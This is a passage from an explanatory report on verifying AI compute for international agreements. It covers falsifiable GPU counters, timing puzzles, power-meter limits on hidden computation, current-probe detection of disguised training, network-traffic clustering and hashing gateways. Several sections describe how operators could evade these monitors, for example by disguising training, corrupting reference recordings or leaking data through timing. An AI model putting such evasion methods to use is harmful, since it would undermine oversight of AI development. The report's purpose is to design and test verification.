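All of these results assume nobody has falsified the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs.

This matters most when a developer owns its machines, because it then controls both the training job and the software that reports on it. A cloud provider can read the counters from outside the customer's software, so they are already useful for checking on customers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not remove the problem, because it relies on an agent running on the enrolled machine, according to the company's *Data Collection Rationale*.

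Missing readings would not prove cheating either. Other Nvidia tools sometimes need the same counters, so DCGM has an ordinary command to pause its readings. It then returns blank values until someone resumes them. A verifier would need rules on how many blanks to accept and how the operator must explain them.

Rahman and Tajdari set out what a trustworthy system would need:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring program has to get its values from a part of the chip or firmware that the operator cannot change.
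- **Measured firmware and software.** When the machine starts, protected hardware calculates a hash of the code it is about to run and signs it. The verifier can then check that the approved firmware, monitoring program and classifier are in place.
- **Signed readings.** A key held in the hardware signs the readings, along with a fresh value that prevents the operator from sending old readings again.

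Signatures are no use without the other two. A signature proves which chip sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the reading was correct when the chip signed it. The protection that the H100 already gives its keys and firmware would have to extend to the counters.

Even these measures might not stop a government that can take the chips apart. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in ordinary processors. They add that Nvidia says the H100's confidential computing mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks.

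### Timing puzzles instead of reading counters

Monfared and colleagues therefore tried to find out how busy a GPU is without trusting any of its readings. An outside computer sends the GPU a puzzle, checks that the answer is correct and measures how long it took. Other work on the chip competes with the puzzle and delays the answer. They tested four kinds:

- **A search puzzle**, like those used in cryptocurrency mining, makes the GPU try many inputs in parallel until one meets a condition. It occupies the general-purpose circuits and the memory.
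- **A sequential puzzle** consists of steps that the GPU has to perform in order. It also uses the general-purpose circuits, and its timing is much more predictable than that of a search.
- **A matrix puzzle** uses the same matrix units as AI training and inference.
- **A memory puzzle** requires the GPU to keep a large block of random data in its own memory and use it to calculate an answer whenever a request arrives.

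A slow answer suggests that other work is using the same part of the chip or, for the memory puzzle, that something has pushed the data out of the GPU's memory. Network delays or an overheated chip could also slow an answer, so one late reply is weak evidence. A fast answer suggests that the relevant part of the chip was free at that moment, but it doesn't show whether the chip was free between puzzles. It also doesn't prove that this particular chip did the work, since the method can at best tell GPU models apart, and another GPU of the same model could have answered.

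The experiments showed the expected delays. On the T4, an older and smaller Nvidia GPU, a language model with 7 billion parameters slowed the search puzzle more than one with 1.1 billion did. On an H100, larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle. The memory puzzle gave the clearest result. With a 60-gigabyte block of data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. A model with 72 billion parameters forced some of the data out of the GPU's memory, which visibly slowed the answers.

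The puzzles would be hard to accept on a machine doing useful work. The first three run continuously, so they use extra power. Monfared and colleagues found that the search and sequential puzzles also noticeably slowed the language model sharing the chip. The memory puzzle runs only occasionally and uses little power, but its data would fill three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100. A smaller job could still fit in the rest.

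Monfared and colleagues describe their signals as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". They did not set a cut-off between normal and suspicious answers or measure how often the method would raise a false alarm or miss real activity. The competing jobs in their tests ran trained models, so the results do not show that the puzzles can distinguish training from inference. The timings also do not give a count of operations.

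The puzzles would be most useful on chips that an operator has declared idle. They would not slow any honest work on those chips, and repeated slow answers would give the verifier a good reason to inspect the machine.

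## Can electricity use show how much computation ran?

A meter on the power cable avoids the problem of falsified readings. Every operation uses energy, which the chip has to draw through a cable that the verifier can monitor. The verifier would own the meter and could install it in existing data centres without changing the chips. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues include off-chip sensors among six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement.

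Electricity readings could help show how much computation a chip did, which is needed to enforce a compute threshold, and what kind of work it was, which is needed to enforce a ban on undeclared training. In experiments published in 2026, total energy was a poor guide to the amount of computation, but the pattern of power over time was a good guide to whether a chip was training a model.

### From energy to operations

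In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expected that a verifier could convert a data centre's energy use into "a reasonable approximation of the number of FLOPs", though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. A year later, Baker and colleagues warned that no simple conversion exists. A chip's utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, and its energy use per operation depends on number format, memory traffic, clock speed and even cooling.

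Power use also depends on the numbers being multiplied, because a circuit uses energy mainly when its transistors switch, and some data cause more switching than others. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix calculation on an A100, changing only the values in the matrices, and found that power differed by up to 67%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites later tests in which power changed by nearly 40% while the running time stayed the same.

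Energy per unit of work also varies for ordinary commercial reasons. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power during 405 runs of language models answering requests. Handling 256 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72, although the arithmetic per token is about the same. Under heavy loads, power stopped rising when the chip reached its limit, and extra work only made requests take longer.

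### A limit on hidden work

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation an operator could hide from a verifier who reads a power meter. They assume that the meter is perfect. They also assume that the verifier has confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran, in the declared number format. The remaining question is how much undeclared work the same chip could have done. Their starting point is a simple model of a chip's power:

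power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power the chip draws whether or not it computes, for example through leakage and cooling. Over a whole period, the energy divides into three parts:

total energy = (energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead energy

The verifier knows the total and the number of declared operations. The energy per declared operation could lie anywhere between a low value, r_low, and a high value, r_high, and the overhead is uncertain too. An honest operator's costs might be at the top of both ranges, so the verifier can raise an alarm only if the total is higher than that. If the real costs are at the bottom of both ranges, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work:

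hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead uncertainty] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The less energy each hidden operation uses, the more of them fit into the same gap.

Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a share of the chip's capacity, meaning the most operations it could have done during the period in the declared number format. If the declared work uses a share h of that capacity, energy limits the hidden share to s·h + b, where:

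s = (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden

b = overhead uncertainty in watts ÷ (r_hidden × peak rate)

Time sets a second limit. The declared work occupies the chip for at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h for anything else. Hidden work may use a faster number format, so let γ be the peak rate in that format divided by the peak rate in the declared one. In the remaining time the chip can do at most (1 − h)·γ. Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies:

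β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work provides more cover. The time limit falls, because more declared work leaves less of the chip free. The operator chooses h, so the verifier has to plan for the point where the two lines cross:

h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ)

worst case β = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

### The result for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the inputs on an A100 in the laboratory, relying on the chip's own energy counter to be accurate. Energies per operation are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

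| Input | How they obtained it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r_low to r_high | 16-bit matrix multiplication with different data and memory locations | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
| r_hidden | Extra energy when they added 8-bit work to a fixed ten-second window | 0.51 pJ |
| Overhead uncertainty | Idle chip, from cold to just after a heavy job, plus a 5% allowance for meter error | 41.2 W |
| Peak rate, 16-bit | Nvidia's published figure | 312 trillion operations per second |
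| γ | Published 8-bit rate divided by 16-bit rate | 2 |

These values give:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10^−12 × 312 × 10^12) ≈ 0.26

worst case β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

β can exceed 1 because it counts hidden 8-bit operations against the chip's 16-bit capacity. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the period. Running 8-bit work at twice the speed for the other 58%, the chip could do 1.16 times as many operations as it could do in 16-bit form over the whole period. The same energy reading would then be consistent with either an honest operator or one that ran nearly three times as many hidden operations as declared ones.

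The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that perhaps no operator can reach. It requires the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all to use as little energy as possible at once, and nobody has shown that this can happen in a single job. It also uses published peak rates. With the rates that Kimpson and colleagues achieved, the limit falls to 0.91. The hidden operations that used the least energy in their measurements were multiplications of zeros, which are useless for training a model.

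They therefore looked for a lower limit by experiment. On a second A100, they compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy, but one run in each pair also did hidden work. The largest hidden load that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, while the formula allows 0.72 at that level of declared work. The true worst case for an A100 thus lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too loose for enforcing a threshold.

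More information would narrow the gap. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden share |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a real language-model layer in 8-bit form (2.53 pJ) | 0.071 |
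| The chip was warm and in use throughout, so its overhead varied less | 0.059 |

The last figure would be good enough for many purposes, but verifiers cannot get close to it now. Re-running the work helps only if the verifier also knows the operator's clock speed, because a chip at a higher clock speed needs a higher voltage and uses more energy per operation. No deployable method can reliably observe that speed from outside, although an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. If the verifier does not know the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. The third row is an assumption about what the operator is hiding, which the verifier cannot confirm by inspecting the declared work.

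Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who assumes that any hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as training usually does. The upper limit is then 0.66, or 0.23 if the verifier can re-run the declared work under the conditions above. The 16-bit assumption is reasonable for the A100, whose 8-bit format holds only integers, but it would be weaker for later chips, which can do some training arithmetic in 8-bit floating point.

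The experiments used only one model of GPU and did not vary its clock speed. Varying it would probably have widened the ranges. A real meter's reading on the power feed would also include losses in the power supply, adding to the uncertain overhead. Kimpson and colleagues do not yet have a formula for many chips behind one meter.

### Recognizing training from a chip's current

The timing of power use is more informative than the total. In training, computing the predictions and corrections takes heavy arithmetic, and then the model's parameters are updated. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the current dips briefly. Inference doesn't have this dip because it doesn't update the parameters.

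Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it about 10 million times a second. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, 930 of ordinary workloads and 680 of disguised training. The ordinary workloads were inference and three kinds of training with 17 open language models, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting.

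Their classifier used 30 features of the signal, none of which depended on its overall strength. It sorted the ordinary recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256, so a much slower and cheaper sensor might do almost as well.

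Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training, each time using a classifier that had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and adding a test for the parameter update raised this to at least 98%. In the examples they timed, the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. For comparison, when Rahman and Tajdari tried disguises against the chip's own readings, the disguise that was hardest to detect cut detection to 43%.

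The main weakness of the experiment is that its recordings of inference covered models reading prompts but not generating answers, which loads the chip differently. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of GPU. The classifier that had learned from examples of disguised training labelled every sample of prompt-reading as training. The one that had not mislabelled only 2.4% of those samples, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A verifier could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

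### Checking the current against declared work

Kimpson therefore tested a different approach, proposed by Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator declares every kind of work the chip will do, and the verifier records the current while the chip does each one. A monitor then flags any current that differs from those recordings. This approach needs no examples of training or of disguises.

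The experiment used 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200, recorded on several days. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The monitor examined five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes inside declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes, typically within three seconds. In separate tests of five kinds of disguise, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training.

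It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and was answering requests for less than half an hour. The data therefore cannot rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during inference.

The monitor's weak point is its reference recordings. One set trains the monitor to recognize declared work, and another sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which the verifier would notice quickly. When idle time was missing only from the first set, the threshold rose to accommodate it, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes without raising an alarm.

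Training during the reference recordings can have the same effect. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold, the monitor could no longer detect the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Its behaviour on declared work did not reveal the problem. Testing the monitor with known training exposed the fault caused by the missing idle time, but would have missed this one, because the corrupted monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

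They would also need to record on several days. In one check, a reference made from a few minutes of a single run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A commercial service with many models and changing demand would need far more recordings than this experiment, which used one small model with 168 million parameters.

Even a correct alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work set off the monitor almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to ask questions and may have an innocent explanation.

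### Detecting training from a building's power supply

Fitting a probe to every GPU in a large data centre would take thousands of them. One meter on the building's supply would be much simpler, but it could not detect the fast changes in each chip's current. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), server power supplies smooth out any change faster than about 50 milliseconds.

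Slower swings in power use remain detectable. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1 405B. In a year of grid measurements, the American utility Dominion found an oscillation of about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds. It came from data-centre workloads, though engineers had at first mistaken it for a stability problem.

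*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm and tests it on simulated power readings. Each simulated data centre ran one main job alongside several smaller training jobs. The detector's task was to tell from five minutes of readings whether the main job was training or inference.

The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the detector has to follow it. It works in three steps:

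1. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame.
2. It finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump between them.
3. It compares the average score along that path with a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1% of inference samples would exceed it.

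The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at every level of rhythm drift tested. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency found 98% of the steadiest runs but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32%. The H100's built-in power sensor averages over one second by default, so it would be a poor substitute.

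Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. The detector still found at least 95% of the training samples in 43 of 46 settings. The most effective disguise they found hid 73% of five-minute samples. But a test that combined the samples over a full day caught 87% of the runs using this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Some of the other 13% would probably have escaped detection however long the verifier watched.

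That disguise made the training less efficient, though it did not slow the chips. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter language model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, or 81% more after better tuning. If a frontier developer needed a similar amount of extra compute, hiding a run would take nearly twice as many chip-hours, which would make the run easier to find by other means. But the experiment's model was so small that the extra compute needed at frontier scale is unknown.

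The simulation needs testing against real data centres. Its training component comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Ko and Zhu could compare it only qualitatively with published power traces, although researchers from Amazon's cloud division and Meta told them that it matched what they had seen in their own work. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference component and did not check it against measurements. If real inference has a stronger rhythm than they assumed, the detector will raise more false alarms.

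The detector may also search too narrow a range of frequencies. It looks for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers training cycles of one to ten seconds. A verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer frames.

Other equipment and workloads can produce similar rhythms. Kimpson and colleagues found one in the A100's power-management system, and inference on large batches of data might produce another. Ansari had argued that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Measurements from the current probes weaken that objection for a single chip, though the non-AI programs tested were mostly short and simple. The objection still holds for a whole building, because any job with a similar cycle could trigger the detector. Batteries that smooth the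 building's demand for the grid could also hide the rhythm, so the verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Why the pattern works better than the total

An operator can greatly change how much energy an operation uses without changing its result. It has less freedom over the rhythm of training, because the chips have to calculate corrections, combine them and update the model. Every effective disguise in these experiments slowed training or made learning less efficient. The detectors are also unaffected by most of what makes energy use hard to interpret. For example, a chip that uses twice as much energy per operation can still show the same dips at the same moments.

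Baker and colleagues outlined three methods for using off-chip sensors. The first converts energy into operations, and the A100 measurements are strong evidence against it. The second counts the hours that chips were active and assumes the declared work ran efficiently. The third checks whether each chip-hour shows the pattern expected from the declared work, and Kimpson's H200 experiment is the best evidence so far that this can work.

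The third method can also put an upper limit on hidden computation, based on time instead of energy. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 A100s for 35 days, enough for about 9.4 × 10^24 operations at the 16-bit rate. If the demonstrated figure of 0.41 applied to every chip, an energy meter could miss 3.9 × 10^24 operations. If pattern monitors work reliably and find that 1% of the chip-hours do not match the declared work, the chips could have done at most 1.9 × 10^23 operations in those hours, even at the faster 8-bit rate. That is about one-twentieth of what the energy meter could miss.

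Nobody has yet shown that pattern monitors are that reliable on a real cluster. Both current-probe experiments used a single GPU, and the data-centre results all come from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several GPUs with an external meter, but did not have the equipment when they published.

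## Can network traffic show which chips worked together?

Counters and power probes can show how busy each chip was, and perhaps that it was training. To apply a compute threshold, a verifier also needs to know which chips worked on the same model. Suppose 10,000 chips together perform 2 × 10^25 operations. If they all trained one model, the run used twice the European threshold, but if they worked in ten equal groups on separate models, each run used only a fifth of it. Petrie and Aarne point out that in both cases a chip examined alone may seem to be doing standard matrix multiplication.

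Chips that train the same model have to exchange data, so a record of how much data each chip sent to each of the others can reveal which ones worked on the same job. Ordinary training produces so much traffic that the groups are easy to find. The evidence is weaker for newer training methods that exchange data only occasionally.

### How training divides the work

Training proceeds in steps, each ending with an update to the model's parameters. Developers divide the work among chips in four main ways, and large runs usually combine several.

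| Method | What each chip or group holds | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model (a replica), with its own share of the data | Corrections to every parameter, at the end of each step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each large matrix | Partial results, many times per step, usually within one machine because the volume is so high |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the model's layers | Intermediate results passed forward and corrections passed back, in small, regular transfers |
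| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts", sub-networks of which only a few handle any one token | Data for each token, sent to the chips with the chosen experts and back |

Data parallelism produces the clearest evidence of a large run. At the end of each step, the replicas average their corrections, called gradients, so that they all remain identical. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 16-bit (two-byte) gradients, one full set is 140 GB. Each replica sends a set and receives the averaged set in return:

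2 × (70 × 10^9) × 2 bytes = 280 GB per step

Some common averaging methods pass partial sums from replica to replica and move about twice as much data. If a step takes ten seconds, 280 GB per step averages 28 GB per second throughout the run.

Copies of a model that are answering users' requests don't need to exchange gradients or any other data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, requires about 10^11 bytes per second between replicas, while a group of 72 chips using it for inference needs only about 10^6. They also measured traffic between two machines with two A100s each. It ran at 1 to 3 GB per second when training smaller models, averaged about 10 KB per second during text inference, and peaked at about 700 KB per second during image generation.

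### From a traffic log to a list of jobs

Cloud companies already collect network records suitable for showing which chips worked together. A network switch can report the sender, recipient, start time, duration and size of each transfer to a separate server. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used these records to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial platform whose customers do not tell the provider what they are running.

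Their method treats the log as a graph, with a point for each GPU and a line between any two that exchanged data. It starts with every GPU in its own group and merges two groups whenever a transfer connects them. The groups that remain are candidate clusters.

The switches don't record traffic inside a machine, so one job can appear in the log as several unconnected groups. For example, a job might run on two machines with eight GPUs each, where each machine holds one replica cut into eight slices. Each GPU averages its gradients with the GPU that holds the same slice in the other machine, so the log contains eight unconnected pairs. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by merging any groups that occupy exactly the same machines, which turns the eight pairs into one job on 16 GPUs. From one minute of traffic among 2,880 GPUs, the method found 19 training jobs, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed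 the result with the teams running them.

The log also shows how the chips divided the work. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs are all the same size, while gradient averaging produces transfers of several sizes. The method used this difference and a consistency check to correctly classify every communicating pair in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each. Since each step ends with a burst of averaging, a verifier could also count the steps and compare the total with the developer's record of the run.

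These customers had no reason to disguise their traffic, and the provider controlled the switches. An operator that owns both the chips and the switches could falsify the log. Even if the log is accurate, the verifier has to leave out shared storage and management servers, which exchange data with every chip and would make all the jobs look like one. It also has to draw a new graph for each period, because operators move chips between jobs and a graph covering a whole year might connect almost everything in the building.

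### Recording membership before a job starts

The FlexHEG design could record a cluster's members in advance by having each guarantee processor encrypt the data that leaves its chip. Chips could then work together only if their guarantee processors had exchanged keys. The procedure relies on public keys, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the holder of the matching private key can read. Petrie and Aarne describe seven steps:

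1. The operator declares a graph of the cluster, with an identity number for each chip and an arrow for each direction in which data may flow.
2. Each guarantee processor reads from the graph which chips it will send data to.
3. It obtains those chips' public keys. It can look them up in a local table or ask an outside governance system for permission. If the outside system approves, it returns the keys and a certificate, and it may limit how much data the chips exchange or for how long.
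4. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key for encrypting its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. They use the session key to decrypt the data that follows.

With the approval option in step 3, the governance system would have a list of each cluster's members without reading any of their traffic. An operator might declare chips and never use them, so the list would be an upper limit on which chips worked together. A chip missing from the list could not join the job because it could not decrypt the other chips' data.

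AI jobs often send the same data to many chips, so each sender uses a single session key for all its recipients. An attacker who extracts the keys from one guarantee processor could therefore read or forge messages from every chip that sends data to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their earlier messages with their private keys. This would expose forgeries but would not stop the attacker from reading messages.

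They estimate that encryption and authentication take about 75 operations per byte. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, carries up to 900 GB per second on an H100, whose peak 8-bit rate is 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second:

(900 × 10^9 × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

By rough estimate, encrypting all NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of an H100's, and encrypting the traffic between the chip and its own memory would take about 11%. Petrie and Aarne would prefer dedicated encryption circuits, which would leave the chip free for AI work. Network switches that add up gradients passing through them would also need guarantee processors.

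### Tapping the cables

Verifiers could instead fit existing data centres with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Optical taps on the much busier internal links would cost 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to copy random samples because there is too much traffic to copy in full.

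A tap captures only the traffic that crosses the links it is on, so a tap between racks misses anything that chips in the same rack send each other. Many links within a rack are copper, which is harder to tap than optical fibre. A simple glass splitter can divert some of the light from a fibre, but a copper tap has to decode the signal and send it on. Baker and colleagues also consider taps on the links between individual chips very difficult to install.

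Taps between racks may be enough if the threshold is high. A rack of 72 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, can perform at most 2.3 × 10^24 operations in a year. A run above the European threshold would need several such racks or several years, although faster chips will reduce this margin.

### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on a data centre's outside links. The gateway would hash all data passing in either direction and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would keep the data for later audits.

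Rival states would struggle to agree on a processor for this job. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The gateway avoids the problem by letting each side check the other's devices.

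The processor that calculates the hashes belongs to the verifier. A glass splitter on its output gives the operator a copy of everything it sends, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the verifier receives nothing else. The splitter has no electronics to tamper with, and both sides can inspect it.

The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic. The operator could encode information in the port numbers and other fields of each packet's header, so the gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before learning the other's, and a calculation combines the two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message. A separate device controlled by the operator releases the hashes on a fixed schedule too, to keep the verifier's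 processor from leaking data through their timing.

The gateway doesn't capture traffic that stays inside the building, so it cannot show which of the site's chips worked together. It can provide evidence that they worked with chips at another site, because the gradients would have to pass through the gateway. An operator could still secretly train a model within the site, but the design is meant to make it infeasible to get the results out.

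It does not fully achieve that yet. As with re-running training, an auditor who re-runs a request has to accept small differences in the result, and the operator could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 fully occupied GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring exactly repeatable inference could prevent most of this leakage.

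The operator might also bypass the gateway by sending data over radio or the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes preventing this with enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, for less than 1% of the cluster's cost. The gateway still needs to be demonstrated in hardware.

Taps could also surround smaller groups of chips. For inference, Cankaya suggests pods of a few hundred chips, since the heaviest traffic would stay inside each pod. A training run would need taps around all its chips, or on the fast links between them.

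A verifier that only needs to rule out large training runs could limit the traffic between pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of about 1 megabyte per second. All the inference they tested stayed below that cap once the model had loaded. At that speed, sending one set of gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model would take 39 hours. They call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because it runs as software on the operator's machines.

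### When the groups are misleading

Chips that exchange data constantly may be running inference, because a large model can occupy dozens or hundreds of connected chips while it serves users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore doubts that traffic within a server can separate training from inference. Heavy traffic between copies of a model is better evidence of training, but reinforcement learning is harder to identify this way because the model learns from scores on many answers it generates, so much of the work is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning and warn that traffic limits may not work against it.

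Chips in the same machines may also be working on different jobs. Customers on the platform that Jiang and colleagues studied can run several jobs on the machines they rent, and two jobs on exactly the same machines would look like one job. That would overstate the size of a run, and an honest operator would have good reason to correct it.

An operator trying to evade a threshold would want one training run to be counted as two smaller ones. It could train a model on one group of chips, save it, and continue on another group. If the two groups never communicated directly, a graph of chip-to-chip traffic would show two separate runs. Cankaya notes that taps on the storage network can capture which weights the machines save and load, and those records could link the two parts.

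### Training that rarely synchronizes

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) explains that developers normally train a large model in one data centre because all the chips exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, requires less frequent exchanges. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the groups combine their changes and continue from the result.

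With 500 steps between synchronizations, average traffic between the groups falls 500-fold. In the earlier example, it would drop from 28 gigabytes per second to 56 megabytes per second. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, sends different parts of the model at different times, which lowers peak traffic. It also uses four bits per value instead of 16, which would reduce the average to about 14 megabytes per second, still well above the proposed cap.

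Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the basic method on their two machines, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 500 steps between synchronizations. Total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Each synchronization still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which their alarm easily detected. They did not test the streaming version, which is designed to avoid such spikes.

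Newer methods also change the shape of the graph. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team had each group exchange parts of the model with a central synchronizer instead of with the other groups. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. A verifier who mistook the synchronizer for a storage server and left it out of the graph would count each group as a separate run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization of all the groups with partial mixing, so a short log might connect only some of them.

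The groups still have to exchange updates, so a sufficiently complete log would record those exchanges. But one minute of traffic would no longer be enough. At ten seconds a step, 500 steps take 83 minutes, so random samples could miss the exchange. The verifier would need continuous totals over hours or days, and would have to treat much smaller transfers as possible links between groups. Some of those transfers would be innocent, such as copying a finished model to another site. Direction can help tell them from training, because a copy travels one way while training sends updates both ways.

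*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that, for the same amount of compute, the final model gets worse as the number of groups or the number of steps between synchronizations increases. An operator who increased either to make a run harder to trace would therefore need more compute to train an equally good model.

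## What do cloud bills, job schedulers and fleet software already record?

Data centres already record who used which chips and for how long, because they have to share the machines out and charge for them. A verifier can therefore sometimes use these records, rather than network traffic, to work out which chips were on the same job. The records are good evidence of how many chips a customer held, but weak evidence of how much arithmetic the chips did.

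### A scheduler record and a cloud bill

On a shared cluster, a program called a job scheduler keeps a queue of jobs and assigns machines to each one. Slurm, an open-source scheduler, is common on research supercomputers and AI clusters. Its accounting database keeps an entry for every job. An entry for part of a large training run might include:

| Slurm field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
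| JobID | 481207 | The job's number |
| User, Account | jlee, pretraining | Who submitted the job, and which budget it came from |
| NodeList | node[001-512] | The machines assigned to it |
| AllocTRES | node=512, gres/gpu=4096 | How many machines and GPUs it held |
| Start, End | 2 March 08:00, 14 March 20:00 | When it held them |
| State | NODE_FAIL | How it ended, here because a machine broke down |

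The job held 4,096 GPUs for 300 hours, or 1,228,800 GPU-hours. The entry would look the same if the GPUs had spent most of that time waiting for data. Slurm can also store GPU utilization, but that figure measures busy time, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

A long training run may appear in a scheduler's records as dozens of jobs, because operators restart it after each breakdown. Users choose the job names, so the names may not show which jobs belong to the same model. Failed jobs also use the hardware, so an auditor who added up only the jobs marked "completed" would undercount the operations performed.

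Amazon's detailed cloud bill can list every rented machine hour by hour, with the customer's account number, the machine's type and identity number, the start and end of the hour, and the charge. One of Amazon's machine types contains eight H100s, so a bill for 512 of these machines over 60 days would show 737,280 machine-hours, or about 5.9 million GPU-hours. The bill doesn't list jobs or programs, and an idle machine normally costs the customer as much as a busy one.

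### The compute provisioning audit

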